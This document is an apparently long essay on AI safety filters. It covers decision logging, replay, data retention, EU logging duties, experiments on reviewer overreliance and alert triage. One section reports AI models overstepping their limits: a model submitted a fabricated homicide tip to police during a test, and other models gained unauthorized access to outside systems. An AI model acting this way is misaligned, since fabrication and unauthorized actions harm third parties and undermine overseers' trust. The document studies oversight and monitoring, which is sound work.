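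Jing and colleagues found that the verdict status can account for most of what a filter blocks. They studied filters that review an AI agent's actions, such as refunds, before the agent carries them out. In each scenario, they kept the action the same and changed only the evidence that someone had authorized it. The action had valid permission in 80 of the 160 test cases.

In one setup, the small model Qwen3.5-9B had to give the policy requirements, its findings and the supporting evidence along with its verdict. In each of three repeated runs, between 117 and 124 of the 160 responses contained no verdict that the software could read, and the software blocked the action each time. In an earlier run, the same setup stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but it judged only 22 of them to be forbidden and stopped the other 58 because the output was unusable. It also let through only 10 of the 80 permitted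 actions. Forcing the output into a fixed format raised that number to 71, and the filter still stopped every forbidden action.

If something similar had happened to the engineer's request, proving ownership, rewording the request or changing the rule would not have helped. Someone would have had to repair the output format. An investigator whose record contained only the word "blocked" would probably have started by checking the rule.

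A reviewer's correction belongs in a new entry that leaves the original verdict in place. If the reviewer overwrote a mistaken block, the record would show that the filter had allowed the request, even though the user had complained that it was blocked.

The operator knows which version of its own instructions was in use, and the developer knows the score, the threshold and the filter version. The request number connects these two parts of the record. Anthropic asks for it when an operator contacts support about a reworded request that the filter still declines, so operators should log it for every block, even if nobody has complained yet.

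### Replay

Replay means running the same input through the same version of the filter with the same settings. If the result matches the record, the investigator has reproduced the decision and can then change one thing at a time, as the deletion test requires.

Suppose the engineer complains three weeks after the block, when version 3.3 of the filter has replaced 3.2. The investigator runs the request through the new version, which scores it 0.64 and allows it. That result doesn't show whether the old version was wrong or why it blocked the request. The investigator then finds a copy of version 3.2 but has only the sentence and the login code, because nobody kept the test file. The request scores 0.58 and passes again. Only version 3.2 with the test file would give the original 0.83. (These scores are invented.) After either attempt, the investigator could easily have decided that the engineer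 was mistaken about the block.

A mismatch can also come from chance. Many guard models generate text with some randomness, so the same input can lead to different verdicts. Jing and colleagues ran each of their setups three times on identical inputs, and the number of forbidden actions that Qwen3.5-9B allowed varied between runs even after they fixed the output format. An investigator should therefore replay a request several times. If the filter blocks it in six runs out of ten, the investigator should include chance in the explanation of the original block.

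Operators generally can't replay a decision by a hosted filter. A refusal from the Claude API doesn't include the filter version, so resending the request tests whatever filter is running that day. With automatic fallback, the second model may also differ, because by default Anthropic chooses it for each category of block, doesn't publish the routing for each model, and can change that routing. An operator who needs consistent behaviour can name up to three fallback models instead, but the filter may still change.

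With stored verdicts, a team can work out what the same filters would have done in a different arrangement without running them again. Jing and colleagues ran three filters on 1,215 requests drawn from public examples of access rules, then combined the stored verdicts in fifteen different orders. They found that placing OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard behind the larger Qwen3.5-27B removed one wrong approval but blocked 171 more of the 767 permitted requests. This method can't show how any of the filters would classify a reworded request.

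Records of individual requests also show damage that doesn't appear in totals. When Jing and colleagues switched from asking for a bare verdict to the fixed format, the number of permitted actions that went through changed by between −3 and +27, depending on the run. In five of the six runs, the new setup recovered some permitted actions and lost others that had worked before. A developer who fixes the engineer's false positive can keep the request as a test case, with permission, and run it through every later version, because the overall false-positive rate could improve even if the login code started failing again.

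### Why allowed content needs records too

A log of blocks contains no false negatives, because the filter let those through. Anyone looking for them needs records of the content the filter allowed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site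 had given no description.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had known nothing about the tip until then, but found it in the website's tip records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and put it at two months. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, reported that Anthropic had found the cases in a review of its models' activity that began in July.

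The case in Anthropic's report concerns a model's behaviour in an internal test, not a filter's verdict on a customer's request, but it shows how an action that nothing stopped is discovered. Someone at Anthropic had to review old activity, and the police could confirm the event only because the website had kept a message it had already classified as spam.

An organisation that keeps transcripts can still miss an incident if its search leaves some out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case, from January 2026, turned up only in August, while staff were collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates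 AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no other case as serious. The models in those tests ran without the cybersecurity filters that come with released models, so a complete log of filter decisions would have contained nothing about any of the four cases.

Few operators can store and search everything. They can keep a random sample, which works well for estimating how often a filter misses something and badly for finding any particular miss. If a share p of allowed requests is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n requests contains at least one of them is

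1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in 10,000 allowed requests is harmful, a sample of 10,000 allowed requests has about a 63% chance of including a harmful one. A sample of about 30,000 raises that chance to 95%. A single event, such as the false tip, has a 1% chance of appearing in a 1% sample, however much traffic there is.

It is better to sample different kinds of requests at different rates. An operator with a threshold of 0.70 might keep every allowed request that scores above 0.50, every action that changes something outside the application, such as submitting a form, and one in a thousand of the remaining allowed requests. Each record should include its sampling rate. When estimating how many harmful requests the filter allowed, an auditor can then count each one found in the one-in-a-thousand group as about a thousand, and each one from the group just below the threshold as one. Without the rates,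 the filter would appear to miss the most harmful requests in whichever groups the operator sampled most heavily.

### How long to keep records, and who holds them

These records contain anything people type, including company code, legal advice and medical questions. Many companies in regulated industries therefore want zero data retention, under which the developer's systems analyse each exchange and then discard it. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it ended that option for its most capable models and started keeping data for 30 days.

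Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, explains why monitoring for misuse requires stored requests. Misuse that shows only in aggregate can be spread over several sessions and accounts, so the monitoring has to compare today's requests with last week's, which it can't do if the developer has already deleted them. For example, if a thief steals an engineer's credentials, each of the thief's requests could look like the engineer's normal work. This is a reason to keep data for some period, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic doesn't claim detection requires 30 days in particular.

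Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt to keep the detection without holding the data. It has three parts, each of which customers can choose separately:

- storage of the activity data in the customer's own cloud account;
- encryption with keys that the customer controls;
- fully automated monitoring by Anthropic's systems, which look for attempts at offensive cyber or biological work and for signs of stolen credentials across a rolling window of traffic.

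Flags go to the customer, whose staff review them, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the content. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing (*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*).

For the login case, this probably puts the flag in front of a better reviewer. The engineer's employer can check in minutes whether the engineer works on that website, which Anthropic cannot. Employees of a bank or law firm may also be cleared to read material that outsiders may not see. But the customer must staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security points out, and pay for the storage. Customers also review flags about their own conduct. The arrangement suits a company whose credentials have been stolen, but it gives less protection if the culprit works on the security team or the organisation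 itself is misusing the model.

Help Net Security points out that Anthropic hasn't said how long the rolling window is, so outsiders can't tell how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could go back to using Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, an arrangement Anthropic had called insufficient.

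Reconstruction is also harder when the customer holds the content and the developer holds the filter, because neither can replay a decision alone. A customer's reviewer may mark the login flag as a false positive, but the developer can't learn from the correction unless the customer passes it on. Contracts for such systems should cover how the two parties will replay decisions and share corrections, and should specify which fields of the decision record accompany a flag.

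Thirty days would be too short for some investigations. The January incident took about seven months to surface, and the false tip took 81 days to reach the police. Both came from Anthropic's own tests, which the customer retention policy doesn't cover, but a customer's incident could go unnoticed for just as long. The Stack reported that customers store data under their own retention policies with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A bank could therefore choose to keep its data longer.

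A sensible compromise is to set a separate retention period for each field. The operator could delete the content after a month and keep the versions, score, threshold, rule, action and keyed hash for a year. After the first month, nobody could replay the login decision unless the engineer still had the files. But an investigator could tell which filter acted and how close the score was to the threshold, and count how many similar blocks reviewers had reversed.

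### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and allow its users to monitor how it operates. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide these systems and the organisations that deploy them to keep the logs for at least six months. For most systems, Article 12 states the purposes of the logs but doesn't list the fields they must contain, so it doesn't specifically require a filter's score or threshold.

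These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on the type of system:

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
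| Systems in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

An assistant that reviews login code would not normally be high-risk, so the Act's logging articles would give the engineer no right to a record of the block. But if an operator built a hiring tool on the same model, the filter would be part of a high-risk system, and the logs could well have to record a block that stopped the tool from assessing an applicant.

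Two exceptions narrow the duties further. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. For systems in Annex I products, the European Commission can limit certain requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

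The regulation also leaves EU data protection law in force for any personal data that these duties involve. A six-month minimum for event logs is therefore not general permission to keep conversations for six months. An operator that stores the content separately can delete it sooner than the log.

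## Testing whether an explanation improves a reviewer's judgement

If the engineer complains about the login block, a reviewer opens the decision record to decide whether to uphold or reverse the block. Even if the record contains a highlight and a rationale that are both faithful, they may not improve the reviewer's decision, and may even make it worse. Testing whether they help requires an experiment on reviewers.

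### The standard experiment

Researchers collect cases with known answers and choose an AI system that gets some of them wrong. One group judges the cases without the system's help, a second sees the system's verdict on each case, and a third sees the verdict with an explanation. The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of the explanation. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether the explanation changed people's decisions or the verdict alone would have done so.

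If the person has the final say, each case ends in one of four ways:

| | Reviewer accepts the verdict | Reviewer rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict is right | Correct outcome | Underreliance |
| Verdict is wrong | Overreliance | Correct outcome: an error caught |

Overreliance means accepting an automated verdict when it is wrong, and researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong verdicts that people accept. That share is hard to interpret alone, because someone who decided whether to accept each block by tossing a coin would accept half of the wrong verdicts, but also only half of the right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, therefore defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

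### Two more correct outcomes, six more missed errors

In this invented example, a filter is right on 80 of 100 cases. One group of reviewers judges the cases with only the filter's verdicts, then a comparable group judges them with explanations.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
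| Filter errors caught, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct outcomes, out of 100 | 78 | 80 |

With explanations, the reviewers catch 4 of the filter's errors instead of 10, and they also overturn 4 of its correct decisions. The result is 80 correct outcomes, the same number the filter would have achieved with no reviewers. A manager who looked only at the last row would still adopt the explanations.

The total also depends on which cases reach the reviewers. If the filter is right on a share a of them, reviewers accept a share x of its right verdicts and reject a share y of its wrong ones, then

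accuracy = a · x + (1 − a) · y

In the example, explanations raise x, the reviewer's accuracy when the filter is right, from 0.85 to 0.95, and lower y, their accuracy when it is wrong, from 0.50 to 0.20. If the filter is right in 80% of cases (a = 0.80), the reviewer's overall accuracy rises by two points. At a = 0.75 the gain disappears, and at a = 0.50 accuracy falls from 67.5% to 57.5%. The filter may well be wrong more often on appeals than in ordinary traffic, because people who appeal tend to have some reason to. The same explanation could therefore improve reviewers' accuracy on ordinary traffic and reduce it on appeals.

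### Explanations mostly make people agree more

Early studies often showed that people who saw an AI's verdict with an explanation did better than people alone. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI systems in those studies were much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%.

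Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The control group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted text for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

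On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights explaining that answer scored 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly raise accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Even explanations written by people didn't significantly raise accuracy.

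Book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving performance on the AI's mistakes by 5% over confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to rely on the AI less because most of them could spot those mistakes unaided. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right. People who review filter decisions rarely get such feedback, so they have less chance to learn when the filter fails.

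A recent experiment comes close to the invented example. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI's advice was right on 75% of the cars, and half of the participants also saw written explanations. With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of the correct advice, compared with 69.9% without them. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations raised overall accuracy slightly, but the four groups in the experiment scored only between 61.8% and 66.9%, below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

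Mishra and colleagues also varied whether people saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. Those who saw them rejected 35.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for those who didn't. Seeing the assessments changed people's decisions only when the two agreed, even though the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its assessments agreed or not. Showing a reviewer the message "two filters flagged this login request" could persuade them in the same way, and two filters with similar training may well make the same mistake.

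Offering arguments for more than one answer hasn't solved the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but the 5.3-point gain where the AI was wrong was not significant. The experiment had no group that saw the two answers without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement.

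### What the meta-analyses add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

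In a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with newer, generative AI systems. Overall, people working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (by 0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments that included explanations.

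That finding fits the invented example as well as it fits the idea that explanations improve judgement. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation that only makes the person agree with it more often will still produce a gain over the person alone. The comparison is also across different experiments, which may differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as exploratory.

The more useful result for a review team may be that people who outperformed an AI on their own did even better with its help. The 2024 analysis cites an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone, and the AI's help raised that to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good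 at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer at the engineer's own company, who knows more than one who sees only the request, has a better chance of improving on the filter.

### Satisfaction and trust are different outcomes

Asking reviewers whether they like an explanation is much easier than finding out whether it helps them. Satisfaction is how people rate the explanation, trust is how far they believe the system, and accuracy is how often their decisions are right. An explanation can raise any one of these without raising the others.

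In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of participants who saw one type of human-written explanation for beer reviews called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. A company that chose its reviewers' screen by asking them what they found useful would have picked the explanations, even though they did not significantly improve accuracy on either task.

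Ratings can even point the wrong way. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people who trusted and liked a design more did worse on the cases where the AI was wrong. In their study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to think first, in one of three ways:

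- they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, and could then change it;
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion;
- they had to click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people working alone identified the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the explained suggestion immediately and 27% for those whom the design made think first. Thinking first helped, but people working alone still did better on these cases. Over all cases, people did better with either kind of design than alone, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. The study had no group that saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the drop to 8% was due to the explanations.

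For the login block, the equivalent would be a screen that shows the request and the rule, and reveals the filter's verdict only after the reviewer has decided. This is probably too slow for every flag, because the reviewer has to do the whole job each time. It seems better to reserve it for decisions such as suspending an account, where an error harms the user more than a delay would.

### Does it help if the verdict is cheaper to check?

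In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that many explanations fail because checking them often takes as much work as doing the task, so people who want to save effort accept the verdict unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking the verdict much easier than doing the task from scratch.

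They tested this in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that predicted which of four exits led out of a maze. Its accuracy was usually 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The path did not measurably reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it did in mazes of 50 by 50, which were hard to solve without help.

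People also accepted more wrong answers when the path came as written directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted, and about as many as with no explanation. In a small group of 15 who saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall, average overreliance was zero. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent, so overreliance depends partly on what a reviewer gains by being right. A team that pays or ranks its reviewers by cases closed per hour encourages overreliance.

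In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argued more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They listed 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld counted highlights of toxic words among the explanations that did not allow verification. The evidence is suggestive, but they classified the studies after the results were known, and five successes are few.

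Fok and Weld add that whether an explanation is faithful is largely irrelevant to such decisions. A reviewer can't tell from even a faithful highlight whether the policy allowed the engineer's request. With a link to the company's code repository that lists the engineer as a contributor, the reviewer could answer that question in a minute, even if the filter never used the repository. Faithfulness still matters to anyone who wants to repair the filter.

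The best evidence for the claim from work close to safety review comes from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), in which people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, but on the 280 where it was least confident it was right on 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of human raters. The researchers then tested ten forms of assistance on such sentences. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence relied on the AI too much, while those who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. When the AI decided the confident cases and these raters decided the others, accuracy reached 91.3%.

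Similarly, in a 2025 experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. People overrelied less when they saw links to sources or contradictions within a wrong explanation.

Some findings also count against the claim, or at least against a simple version of it. As the raters in the DeepMind study gained practice, the evidence they were shown stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that included the AI's opinion became harmful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations and sources can reduce people's willingness to ask follow-up questions. The highlights that helped people catch errors on book reviews were of the kind that Fok and Weld say cannot be verified.

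Some judgements also don't divide into facts that a person can check. Xu and colleagues split questions into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts and by 25 on long reading passages, but it didn't rise on three sets of cases about deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation but not whether anyone in it was being deceptive. A reviewer has the same difficulty judging whether a login request comes from an engineer or an intruder. An intruder can also supply false evidence, such as a comment that names them as the code's owner.

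An easily verified explanation therefore seems most useful when a fact decides the case and the reviewer would otherwise take a long time to find it. The one-sentence login request resembles a small maze because the reviewer can read it in seconds. The uploaded test file might resemble a large one. If the filter reacted to attack strings on line 2,140, a link to that line would spare the reviewer a long search and let them see immediately that the strings belong to a test. A general paragraph about cybersecurity risk would not shorten the search.

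### People who moderate content for a living

Most of these experiments used members of the public recruited online. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) instead studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 2,400 posts labelled on screen as reported for possible harm. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule, and a third with tags on the words that broke it, such as "target" or "dehumanising comparison". To imitate a fallible system, the researchers included 10% harmless posts with invented grounds for removal and 10% harmful posts with wrong explanations.

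The moderators took about 18 seconds per post. The tags saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the rule text saved no time. Most moderators said they looked at the rule text only when in doubt, which makes sense for people who already know the policy. An operator's staff may see a filter's rules only once a month, so they could find the text more useful.

Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on the harmless posts or the ones with wrong explanations. This is better than the earlier studies would suggest. Calabrese and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which wrong explanations changed paid online workers' minds about whether a post was hateful. Experience may protect moderators from this. However, the explanations came from human annotations with a limited number of planted errors, whereas the best model available at the time would have produced wrong explanations about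 half the time.

The order of the rounds also mattered. Every moderator who became slower with tags had seen them in the first of the three rounds, while still getting used to unfamiliar posts. A team that measures only its first week with a new screen could easily reject a useful one.

Eighty-four percent of moderators preferred the tags. But in a survey from the same year, *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI experts how useful and trustworthy they expected written explanations of abusive language to be, then showed them examples from four language models. After the experts saw the examples, their average ratings fell by 47.78% for usefulness and 64.32% for trustworthiness. They complained most often of faulty logic and vagueness.

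The survey is weak evidence about explanations from current filters, because those models, among them Llama 2, are now far out of date and it measured opinions rather than decisions. The experts' preferences may have changed less. Nearly three quarters preferred explanations that matched human reasoning, and only a fifth wanted them to match the model's. Readers with that preference would favour a plausible rationale from a filter whether or not it was faithful.

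### A test that a team could run

The following test is for a team that already reviews filter decisions and is considering adding explanations to its review screen. The test requires 12 reviewers and 300 past cases.

1. **Establish the right answers.** Have at least two experts judge each case under the written policy without seeing the filter's verdict. Put cases on which they disagree in a separate set, because nobody can score those as right or wrong.
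2. **Seed filter errors.** Choose 180 cases that the filter got right and 120 that it got wrong, half of them wrong blocks and half harmful requests that it allowed. Use real mistakes where possible, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Give some of the right verdicts a wrong explanation.
3. **Prepare three screens.** One shows only the case, one adds the filter's verdict, and one adds the verdict and the explanation. If the explanation screen includes the score, the verdict-only screen must include it too.
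4. **Rotate the cases.** Split them into three equal sets with the same mix of errors. Each reviewer sees every case once and uses each screen for one set. Vary which screen comes first and which set goes with it.
5. **Time each case.** Start the clock when the case opens and stop it at the decision. Begin each round with 20 practice cases and leave them out of the results.
6. **Score right and wrong verdicts separately.** Report the share of right verdicts accepted, the share of wrong blocks reversed, the share of wrongly allowed requests caught, and the median time. On the screen without a verdict, count how often reviewers reach the right answer on the same groups of cases.
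7. **Ask for opinions last.** Record satisfaction and trust after the final round, and don't combine them with the other scores.

Each screen then yields 1,200 decisions, 480 of them on cases that the filter got wrong. That second number limits what the test can detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real change between two rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each screen needs about

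n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

decisions on wrong verdicts. A fall in the share of errors caught from 50% to 40% needs 384. The formula assumes independent decisions, and several decisions by the same reviewer or on the same case are not fully independent, so the surplus is useful. Wrong blocks alone provide 240 decisions per screen, enough only for a change of about 13 points. The 20 filter errors in the invented example would be too few even for its large drop from 50% to 20%.

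The test contains far more errors than ordinary work, so when the team puts the measured rates into the accuracy formula above, it should use the share of verdicts the filter gets right in ordinary work. Seeing so many errors may also make reviewers more suspicious, in which case they will catch a larger share of errors in the test than on a normal day.

Before looking at the results, the team should decide how many extra missed errors it would accept in exchange for faster work. For instance, it might adopt explanations that cut review time by at least 5%, provided that the numbers of wrong blocks and wrongly allowed requests reviewers catch each fall by no more than a stated margin. It should repeat the test with new cases after a few months, because the raters in the DeepMind study stopped benefiting from evidence as they became better at the job.

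## What an incident responder needs when a flag arrives

Incident responders receive as many cases as the filter flags, unlike reviewers in an experiment, whose number of cases is set by the researchers. Suppose an AI service handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter has a recall of 95%, so it flags 95 of the harmful requests. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 5,000. The responders therefore receive about 5,095 flags a day, of which 95 are correct, a precision of 1.9%. At three minutes each, the flags take about 255 hours to review, a full day's work for 32 people.

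This is a fairly good filter. Its precision is low because harmful requests are so rare:

precision = p · r / [p · r + (1 − p) · f]

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the recall, and f is the share of harmless requests that the filter flags. Catching every harmful request would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%. For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would have to reduce f from 0.5% to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,500. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares filters that refused 0.1% of conversations. At that rate the service would have about 1,000 false flags a day, and a precision of 8.7% if recall stayed at 95%.

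### Shortening the queue

Responders can choose what to review and how long to spend on it, though they can't make harmful requests more common. The table compares some ways of doing this under three invented assumptions. Of the 95 right flags, 80 are among the 500 with the highest scores. The false flags come from 1,500 accounts and the right ones from 20 others. A one-minute check closes 90% of the harmless cases and none of the harmful ones.

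| Method | What responders review | Hours a day | Harmful requests they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5,095 flags for three minutes each | 255 | 95 |
| Ranking by score | The top 500 flags for three minutes each | 25 | 80 |
| Grouping by account | 1,520 accounts for four minutes each | 101 | 95 |
| One-minute check | 5,095 flags for one minute each, then 595 for three more | 115 | 95 |
| Grouping, then a one-minute check | 1,520 accounts for one minute each, then 170 for four more | 37 | 95 |

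Ranking saves the most time, but nobody looks at the other 15 harmful requests. It also requires scores that differ. If nearly all flags score 0.99, as they might with the reasoning guard that Na tested, the top 500 are close to a random sample and would include only about nine correct flags.

Grouping flags by account cuts the responder's work by 60%, even though precision, the share of cases that are correctly flagged, falls from 1.9% of flags to 1.3% of accounts. A manager who judged the change by precision would think it had failed. Grouping also lets the responder see all of an account's flags together, but it doesn't help against an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts.

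Responders who spend only a minute on each flag will close some correct flags by mistake. If they close 10% of them, the recall of the whole system falls from 95% to 85.5%. Spot checks are unlikely to reveal this, because responders would close about 4,500 false alarms a day along with nine or ten correct flags, and a random sample of 100 closed flags would have only about a 19% chance of including a mistake. It is more efficient to mix some old flags with known answers into the queue and count how many the responders catch.

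A quick check also needs information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Facts the filter didn't have are more useful for this than more detail about its verdict, which may not help because something in all 5,095 requests pushed the score over the threshold. Suppose 57 of the 95 right flags, but only 50 of the 5,000 false ones, come from accounts that asked about several unrelated companies' login pages that week. A flag from such an account has a 53% chance of being right, compared with 0.8% for a flag from any other account.

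### Correct alarms about harmless events

People who defend computer networks have long worked with similar odds. Many organisations send the alerts from their security tools to a security operations centre, a team that decides which ones to investigate. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts that one centre received between 2018 and 2022, roughly 79,000 a day. In a presentation of the work, Yang (2024) counted 227 reports of true attacks. Those reports go back to 2002, so the two figures can't be used to calculate what share of the alerts were true attacks.

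Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21, most of them in Britain. The title comes from a lead analyst who estimated that 99% of the team's alarms were false but said they still had to look at them. Long exposure to false alarms causes alert fatigue, in which people get so used to dismissing alerts that they dismiss real ones too. In the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target, which the paper recounts, a detection tool found the malware and a team in Bangalore passed on the alarm, but the team in Minneapolis ignored it, possibly because they distrusted the tool.

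Most of the alarms in that 99% were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", which correctly match their rule but have a legitimate cause. For example, one customer sold a product called a drop table. Every sale set off a database attack alarm, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, since real attackers use the same words.

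The login block is also a benign trigger. According to the decision record, the filter applied a rule about ways around a login, and the engineer's request fits that description. Highlighting the matching words could be faithful without helping the responder decide, because an attacker's request would match in the same way.

Responders should have two labels for closing a false flag. One is for requests the rule doesn't cover, where the developer may need to retrain the filter. The other is for legitimate work the rule does cover, where the remedy is an exception, such as wider access for verified security staff. If both are recorded as "false positive", the developer may retrain a filter that applied its rule correctly.

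### What practitioners say they want

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people about security tools that use machine learning for *Everybody’s Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023). The interviewers described four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the history of the suspicious file or address. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 expected each kind to help, but many had never used them. Only two of the 18 were security analysts, and seven were managers.

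Ten interviewees wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the event itself. Nobody mentioned the confidence score as a way to understand the event. Interviewees also wanted similar cases to come from recent months and from their own environment. For the login flag, this would mean earlier requests from the engineer's company, even if a request from elsewhere had more similar wording. Some worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

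Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people working in security operations centres and interviewed 24. During triage, when analysts decide which alerts deserve attention, interviewees wanted a short summary, the signs of an attack and the next steps. They tended to skip charts of how much each feature contributed. They wanted more detail for later investigation, and to know how several alerts fitted together as one attack. A manager shown a 92% confidence score would want to know which logs or past incidents it was based on.

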